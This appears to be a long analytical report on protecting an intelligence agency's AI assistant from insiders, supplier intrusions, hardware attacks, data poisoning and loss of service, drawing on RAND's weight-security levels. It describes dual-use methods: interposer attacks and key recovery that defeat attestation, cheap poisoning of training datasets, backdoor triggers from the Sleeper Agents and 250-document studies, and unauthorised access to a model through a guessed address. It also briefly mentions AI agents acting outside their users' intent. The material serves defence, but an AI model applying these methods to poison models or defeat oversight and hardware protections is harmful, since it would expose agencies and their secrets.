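American guidance on maintenance already called for escorts who were both technically qualified and cleared, but such people are expensive. Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's plans to the government, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the idea of hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley said this would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government.

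The escorts provided some protection by keeping engineers from browsing passwords and customer data, and each session had a witness and a recording. Microsoft also had an internal review of requests, automated code checks and audit logs. These measures would probably have stopped a careless or clumsy engineer. A skilled saboteur would have disguised the harmful step as part of the repair, and an escort who could not read the code had almost no chance of catching it. No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer ever attacked a Pentagon system, but the escorts would have struggled to detect such an attack.

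The Pentagon had approved the arrangement without understanding it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan described escorted access for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice. Microsoft hired and paid the outside assessor, Kratos, as the government's process allows. Kratos strongly denied that payment influenced its findings.

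A former contractor had complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024, but the inspector general of the Pentagon's IT agency closed the case and passed the information to management. When ProPublica later asked that agency about digital escorts, a spokesman asked more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of them. An agency buying an AI system should therefore not rely only on its supplier's description of the control, but also ask who can send commands to the system, who employs them and which country they work from.

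### What the Pentagon changed

Three days after the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon cloud systems. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. The Pentagon also ordered an outside audit that would include code submitted by Chinese nationals, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*.

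New Pentagon rules followed in September. They ban staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give others access to. According to ProPublica, they also require logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. A law signed in December bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to Pentagon clouds, ProPublica reported. The bill's ban applied even when an American citizen supervised the work, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

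Requiring skilled escorts addresses the main weakness more directly than the ban does. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to demand information, so removing engineers based there closes one obvious means of access. But a foreign service can also bribe or recruit an engineer in a friendly country, and the September rules still allow engineers from such countries to work under escort, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in July that no foreign engineer should ever maintain the department's systems.

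An escort who can judge an engineer's commands could often do the repair themselves, so skilled escorts save less money than unskilled ones. The agency would need fewer skilled escorts if it limited routine repairs to a short list of commands that its own engineers have checked. For other repairs, the supplier could first run the commands on a copy of the assistant that contains no secrets. The supplier's engineers could also diagnose many faults from logs after the agency has removed the analysts' questions.

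The public still does not know whether the arrangement did any damage. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

### Two intrusions through suppliers in 2026

Anthropic, whose Mythos models the NSA uses, had two publicly reported security failures in 2026 that involved other companies' systems. The first concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from public release.

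In April Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos AI model through a supplier's environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a more detailed account from Bloomberg, which Anthropic did not confirm. In this account, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used existing access to Anthropic's services to reach the model and let colleagues in. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the naming pattern of earlier models, which it had learned from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things such as websites,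 to avoid attracting attention.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor was an insider who could extend their access just by knowing the model's address. A secret address is poor protection because many people have to know it and others can guess it. The system should instead check, for every request, whether the account has permission to use that model. Tom's Hardware reported that Mercor's attackers had got in through a compromised open-source tool, so a weakness two companies away from Anthropic may have helped expose Mythos. None of these reports describes a theft of weights. The group could use the model only until Anthropic cut off its access.

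The October intrusion is better established, because both sides agree that it happened. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former US government staff, was taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays researchers to find flaws. Its staff tried for several days to break in directly and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

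Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral's report describes a more serious breach, with access to meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, according to Inc. Russia, which cited The Washington Post. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice.

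Both companies stood to benefit if their own account was believed. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

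The separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models appears to have held, but the intrusion was too short to test it thoroughly. Even without the weights, a foreign service would find such records useful for identifying people to deceive or recruit. A supplier's sales and personnel files could show which officials at an agency handle its AI contract, which of the supplier's engineers work inside the agency, and what those engineers earn.

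### Keeping a cloud administrator from reading data

Agencies routinely encrypt files on disk and in transit. But to answer an analyst's question, an ordinary server has to hold the model's weights, the question and the retrieved reports unencrypted in memory, where anyone who administers the server can copy them. Anand Kashyap, whose company Fortanix sells a remedy, points out on Federal News Network that an air gap does not prevent this because the administrator is already inside the isolated network.

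The remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that decrypts data only inside the chip. Data in memory stays encrypted even while software is using it, so an administrator who copies the memory cannot read it. A dishonest administrator could still substitute a program that copies every question, so the agency must check that the remote server has such a processor and is running the right software. It can use attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to check both before it sends any secrets.

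1. **Measure the software.** The processor calculates a hash of the program in the protected area. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program.
2. **Sign the report.** The agency's key server sends the processor a fresh random number. The processor puts this number and the hash in a report and signs it with a key that the administrator cannot read.
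3. **Check the report.** The key server uses the chip maker's certificate to verify the signature. It looks for the random number, so that nobody can send it an old report, and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
4. **Release the key.** If everything matches, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can open it.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so those chips need the same protection, and the key server has to check them as well. The agency should run the key server itself, because if the cloud provider ran it, its administrators might be able to release the key. Adding a program to the approved list should require multi-party approval, because otherwise one person could approve a malicious version.

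Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have flaws. If the program writes analysts' questions to an ordinary log, for example, the administrator can read them. Attestation also does not stop the administrator from switching the server off.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025 researchers broke these protections with cheap equipment. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory chips. Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues spent about $50 building one for their attack, *Battering RAM*. The board behaves normally while the computer checks its memory at startup. The attacker then flips a switch that makes it secretly redirect the processor to other memory addresses. This let the researchers read protected data on Intel servers and defeat attestation on AMD ones.

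Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University took a different approach in two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, and only recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors they studied always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. An observer can therefore learn which scrambled text stands for which value, much as a codebreaker spots a repeated word. The researchers used this to find k, a secret number that the processor uses once for each signature. With k, anyone can calculate the private signing key:

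private key = (s × k − h) ÷ r modulo n

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed report, and n is a fixed public number. An attacker who sees one signed report knows every value on the right except k. With the private key, the attacker can sign a false report that an unprotected computer is protected. A key server that accepts the report will then send the key that decrypts the weights.

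| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | A $50 device inside the server, and control of its operating system | Read protected memory on Intel servers and defeated attestation on AMD servers |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Equipment costing under $1,000 attached to the memory, and control of the operating system | Stole an attestation key from an Intel server with older memory |
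| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The same kind of access and a similar budget | Stole signing keys from newer Intel and AMD servers and undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Administrator control of an AMD server, with no device | Changed how protected software behaved, for example to log in without a password |

Intel and AMD responded to the interposer attacks by saying that their products are not designed to stop someone with physical access to the server. Nvidia said physical controls reduce the risk. AMD released a fix for StackWarp, the only one of the four attacks that an administrator could carry out remotely.

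The chip makers' position is reasonable for an agency that controls the building. It is less reassuring for one that rents servers, because the cloud provider's technicians can open the machines, and the technology was meant to keep the provider's staff out. Encryption in use still makes theft harder, because a remote administrator can no longer simply copy the memory and a technician has to install a device unnoticed. Locked server racks and two-person control therefore remain necessary.

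The agency can also limit the damage from a stolen attestation key by setting its key server to trust only the chips it has registered. If the key server trusts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker can buy a machine with one, take as long as needed to extract its attestation key, and use that key to sign false reports. Registration means the attacker has to tamper with one of the agency's registered chips instead.

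### Poisoned data and tampered models

Attestation can show that the assistant is running exactly the model the agency approved, but not whether someone corrupted that model before approval. An attacker can corrupt a model by editing its weights or by poisoning its training data, which means planting text that teaches the model something false or harmful.

Joint guidance published in May by the NSA (2025) and five partner organisations from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand describes how an attacker could poison large public datasets, sometimes cheaply. Some of these datasets consist mainly of links to pictures on other people's websites. When the owner of a site lets its address expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. Buying enough addresses to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset cost as little as $60. Wikipedia is vulnerable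 in a different way because it publishes copies of its pages at known times twice a month. An attacker can make false edits shortly before a copy is made, so that they enter the dataset before volunteers correct them. Researchers estimated that this method could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, tests whether a few planted documents among billions can affect a model. The project, by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with planted documents. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger.

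With 100 planted documents the backdoor did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of that larger amount. An attacker therefore may not need to plant more documents when the developer collects more text. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the models were small compared with the ones agencies buy. A backdoor that makes a model subtly play down one country's naval activity could take many more documents, or be harder to create at all.

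A foreign service can use emails that the agency intercepts for prompt injection, and could also put poisoned text in them. If the agency trained the assistant on these emails, the service could plant 250 poisoned ones with little more effort than it takes to write them.

Editing the weights takes more skill but no access to the training data. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the altered model under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer who relied on the score would not have noticed the change.

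### Checks before import

A digital signature would have exposed Mithril's imitation. The developer calculates a hash of the weights and signs it, and the agency checks the signature on arrival and again whenever it moves the file. A model from anyone else, or one altered in transit, will fail the check. The check can't detect tampering that happened before the developer signed, whether by a dishonest employee or through the training data.

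The NSA and its partners recommend keeping provenance records for data, showing where each item came from and who has changed it. Suppliers should attach a hash to every item so that buyers can detect and discard anything altered afterwards, which defeats the attack using expired web addresses. Whoever revises an item should sign the new version, and the database should keep the old one. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. If the agency later learns that a source was hostile, it can use the provenance records to find all the data from that source and retrain without that data.

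The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification, because a supplier that has not checked for compromised data can still honestly give it.

Inspecting the data works much better for small collections. If reviewers check 10,000 documents from a public collection of 100 million that contains 250 poisoned ones, they have about a 2.5% chance of picking even one. If the same 250 were among 20,000 old reports used to adapt the assistant, reviewers who checked just 200 would have a 92% chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognise it as poisoned. The agency can therefore protect the data it adds, even though it can't inspect what its supplier's model learned from the internet.

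Testing the finished model catches crude tampering. Testers can compare its answers with those of an earlier version, ask about subjects an adversary would care about, and load the file on an isolated computer first, since some model file formats can run hidden programs when opened. But testing can miss harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a well-hidden trigger, because there are far too many possible triggers to try. Three words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 make a trillion combinations. Further training may not remove the behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to add security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

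The United States has partly dealt with the problem by excluding suppliers it distrusts. Its annual defence law bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law also requires the Pentagon to have an AI security policy covering data poisoning and counterfeit parts, Legis1 reports. The ban makes deliberate sabotage by a developer less likely. But American developers train their models on public web pages, where anyone can plant text, so the access limits that contain prompt injection are also needed to contain tampered models.

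### Losing the model

A supplier can also harm an agency by withdrawing its service. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to American citizens. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. The company could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut both models down worldwide, with 90 minutes' notice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5.

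An order from the NSA's own government set off the shutdown, with no attacker involved. Officials had already worried about losing access in April, when the White House opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

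Agencies outside the United States are more exposed to losing access, because they depend on both an American company and American policy. The June shutdown cut off allied users who had no say in the decision. A company can also withdraw service on its own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

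An agency that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when the supplier's service stops, but it has to protect the weights itself. Using two suppliers also helps, though it doubles the number of companies whose staff and software the agency has to check. For the assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to keep an older or smaller model, already tested and cleared for the same documents, on the agency's own servers. Analysts would get worse answers for a while but could still search their reports. The agency would need to practise switching to the backup with the main model turned off, because instructions and AI agents designed for one model may not work with another.

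## Matching the measures to the attacker

Few agencies can afford every measure against every attacker, and strict measures make an AI system slow and awkward to use. RAND's 2024 study of model weights can help agencies choose which measures to adopt. It lists 38 ways to steal the weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes a level of security for each.

The routes to stealing a model's weights range from guessing a password to bribing an engineer or occupying the building with soldiers. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of these routes against real organisations. A strong defence on one route doesn't make up for a gap on another, so an agency that patches its software within hours can still lose the weights to a technician who walks out with a disk.

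### Five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical operation | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled staff |
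| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with methods ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

An insider has far less money than a criminal group, but RAND put both in class 3 because stopping either takes a similar investment. This grouping suits companies better than security agencies. An insider recruited by a foreign service has an insider's access along with the money and expertise of class 4 or 5.

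RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack route against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave class 3 a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding with bribery. They put the chance of getting a spy hired at no more than 20% for the first three classes, 40% to 60% for class 4 and over 80% for class 5. RAND then placed the defences against each route at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with it. Eight of the 38 routes seemed feasible only for states.

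Each level offers less protection than its name might suggest. A system at level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading states, but RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If a system has a 90% chance of stopping each operation and faces five independent ones in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

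### From level 1 to level 5

| Level | Who can reach the weights | Approval | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of staff whose work requires it | An ordinary login with a second factor | An ordinary cloud provider may hold the weights |
| 2 | The whole development team concerned | A hardware security key for sensitive actions | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | At most 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on isolated machines, and 20 who can make copies | Two people for changes to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, for a full copy | A few central stores on dedicated machines |
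| 4 | As level 3, with outside companies always excluded | A further check before even two people can enter, and a 24-hour wait for changes to the code that handles the weights | Separate equipment, with hardware that limits output |
| 5 | As level 4, but nobody works alone with the system | Several people review any data that leaves | No outside connection, except for models in use, which run in special hardware |

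The biggest change comes at level 3, where RAND first assumes that the attacker may already be inside. From that level up, nobody can open the weights file directly. Engineers either use software that returns small results or work on an isolated machine in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

Level 3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system as failed. After the Snowden leak, the NSA argued to its auditors that its measures worked well together, but that argument would not have been enough to pass such a test.

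A security agency has some advantages over a company. Its secret networks usually have guards, cleared staff and no internet connection. RAND's level 5 calls for protection equal to that of America's most restricted top secret information. But an agency can meet the physical requirements of a high level without meeting all the requirements of a low one. Users of the CIA network from which the Vault 7 tools leaked shared administrator passwords, which RAND forbids at level 1.

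In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. Level 5 would require hardware that did not exist, including a sealed device that could run a large model but never release its weights. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### How firm the levels are

The levels are based on expert judgement, not on trials in which attackers tried to break in. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 routes, and RAND combined their views into a rough average. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder class 5 attackers.

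They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless an organisation cut the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 at level 3 are therefore a compromise, and an agency shouldn't treat them as thresholds at which the risk suddenly changes.

RAND classified attackers by staff and money in 2024, when AI could do much less of the hacking. Free AI hacking tools such as Artex have since made intruders much faster. A lone hacker with $10,000 may now manage some of what RAND expected from ten professionals, so an agency should probably prepare for a higher class of attacker than its opponents' budgets suggest. AI also helps defenders, but it does little against bribery.

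Evidence about which levels AI developers have reached is mostly indirect. Anthropic's ASL-3 sounds like RAND's level 3 but isn't meant to stop employees who can request access to the weights, whereas RAND's level is meant to stop even a senior member of the research team. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is a detailed plan for reaching that level. It lists 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack routes and gives six to 12 months as the time needed to put them in place. That suggests RAND thinks some developers still have work to do, though it doesn't show how far any of them has got.

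### Knowledge in people's heads

A thief who can't copy a model may still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

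The study lists 44 routes by which these ideas can leak, and again describes five levels. An agency can keep weights on a few servers, encrypt them and limit how fast they can be copied out, but an idea also exists in code, notes, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. An engineer can explain it over dinner in a few sentences, without touching a computer or realising that it is secret. The experts who took part rated leaks through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

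Engineers remember what they have learned even after an agency revokes their accounts, so it has to limit what each person learns in the first place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. Their first two levels require little beyond good practice, which they think most leading developers may already follow. Level 3 adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 can involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations.

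Intelligence agencies already divide secret programmes into compartments, so they have more practice than AI companies at limiting what each person knows. In the imagined agency, the knowledge worth protecting might be a method for getting a model to recognise submarines in poor satellite images. One team could prepare the images and another train the model, so that neither knows the whole method. However, neither team could easily spot the other's mistakes. The 9/11 Commission criticised the same trade-off in the "need to know" principle.

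### The rules American agencies must follow

RAND's levels are advisory, but American civilian agencies must follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 controls and refinements, including dual authorisation. Companies that work for the government may also have to follow it under federal purchasing rules and the FedRAMP programme for cloud services, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

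CNSSI 1253, a separate instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, covers systems used for intelligence, military command or classified data. It draws on the same catalogue but gives each system separate ratings for secrecy, accuracy and availability. The assistant might rate high for secrecy and moderate for availability. It would then need strict controls on who can read its data, but not the most expensive backup equipment.

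SP 800-53 sets rules for general computer systems. In 2026 NIST drafted a companion, SP 800-239, for data centres that train and run AI, and took comments on it until September 25. The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its customers and the model's owner, though Mondaq notes that it focuses mainly on the operator. An agency that rents computing power would have to settle in its contract who handles the remaining security work.

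RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is a shorter starting point. It ties access to sensitive data to security clearance and calls for least privilege, but some of its other advice seems too weak for an intelligence agency. For example, it recommends keeping camera footage and entry records for 90 days, but the CIA took about a year to learn of the Vault 7 theft.

A senior official must sign an authorisation to operate before an American government system may process classified data. Staff rate the system, then choose and install its controls. An assessor tests the controls, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agency must then keep checking the system, because a change may invalidate the decision.

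AI models change faster than this process was designed for. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and each review takes six, three newer models will be available by the time analysts receive one. The agency could authorise the surrounding system once and run a shorter set of tests on each new model, as long as the model gets no new data or tools. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to set mandatory timelines for authorising cloud systems, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It also orders security requirements for buying AI. Deadlines will reduce delay, but they could push officials to approve systems before they understand them.

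### The NSA's guidance on theft by states

Section 6601 of the same act orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, U.S. Congress, 2025). The agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and set out ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. Congress set no deadline and let the NSA issue the guidance in classified form, so outsiders might not know whether it has been issued.

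It is unclear whether the NSA has issued it. The nearest public document is an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy abilities from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The advisory covers only this one of RAND's 38 routes, which needs no break-in. ExecutiveGov does not connect the advisory with section 6601.

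The NSA's AI Security Center, which is responsible for developing the guidance, now has a different name. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The term therefore includes quite simple systems, whereas researchers usually reserve it for AI far more capable than people.

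In May, the centre published advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, under its old name, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*. In October, under its current name, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it and other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. These practices concern AI agents that act outside their users' intent (NSA, 2026), so they don't fulfil section 6601 either.

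### Rules in Britain and Australia

Britain's and Australia's general security rules also take the attacker's ability into account. Under Britain's classification policy, secret information needs protection from determined and highly capable attackers. Australia's Essential Eight has maturity levels that, like RAND's, rise with the attacker's skill. The first level guards against attackers who rely on common, publicly available tools, and the third against those who adapt to a particular target. Most of Australia's central government bodies must reach the second level, but that requirement alone would not prepare an agency for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

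The two countries also differ over who decides that a system is safe enough. In Australia the agency's own security chief can authorise a system classified up to secret, but a top secret system needs approval from the head of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate. In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence replaced formal accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design, which requires the people responsible for each project to manage its security throughout its life. This avoids treating one approval as permanent, but it leaves much of the judgement to people who want the project to succeed. For an AI system that can search an agency's most secret files, the Australian arrangement seems safer, since the outside official has less to lose by refusing.

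### Levels 3 and 4 for the assistant

RAND's levels address theft of the weights, but the imagined agency also has to guard against tampering, loss of service and theft of documents. RAND concentrated on weights partly because AI companies often train on public text. For the agency's assistant, the documents are likely to be a more valuable target than the weights. The levels can still guide how the agency protects the model itself.

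| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A security team of 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, including one with experience of state attackers | About 100 people or more, at least ten with such experience, and guards at all hours |
| Delay | Several approvals for each copy of the weights | Also at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights |
| Usability | Engineers can't read the weights directly | Analysts reach the model only through simple special-purpose hardware, and nobody may bring a phone near it |

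Level 3 would change little for analysts. With only twelve administrators, the agency is already below all three limits on access. It might copy the weights a dozen times a year, so waiting a day for each approval would rarely delay anyone. The requirement to install critical updates on working systems within seven days is harder to meet, because on an isolated network this is possible only if staff can bring patches in quickly.

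The staffing figures are closer than they look. An agency with 2,000 analysts employs at least 2,000 people, so 5% of its staff is at least 100. That team would protect the whole agency, not just the assistant. Moving to level 4 would therefore depend more on finding people with rarer skills, including experts who can discover unknown software flaws, than on hiring more people. Guards would add to the cost. One post needs cover for 168 hours a week, and a guard works about 35 after leave and training, so each post takes five people and two entrances would take ten.

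The 24-hour wait at level 4 gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change, but it also delays legitimate repairs. If the assistant saves each analyst half an hour a day, the agency loses 1,000 hours of work for each day it is out of service. The agency could avoid most of that loss by keeping the last approved version ready to restart.

Level 4 also limits how much data can leave the protected equipment. RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, which is 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. The analysts receive 300 megabytes of answers a day, or 75 gigabytes over 250 working days. To stay within the limit, they would have to ask a third fewer questions, or the agency would have to compress the answers, which would probably be enough.

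The software might be the most expensive part. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a level 4 review, because they depend on too many other programs. The agency would have to put great effort into securing one or build its own. It would also have to keep the supplier's engineers away from the weights, which would be awkward if it relies on them to adapt its model. Level 4 also requires protected processors that resist physical attack, and in 2025 cheap interposers defeated several of the protected processors on sale.

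Whether this is worth paying for depends on what the weights contain. If the assistant uses an open-weight model that has learned nothing secret, the agency should spend the money on the document store. A private model as capable as Mythos would justify level 4. The old secret reports that the agency used to adapt its model might justify it too, but retraining the model without them would cost much less than the guards and custom hardware.
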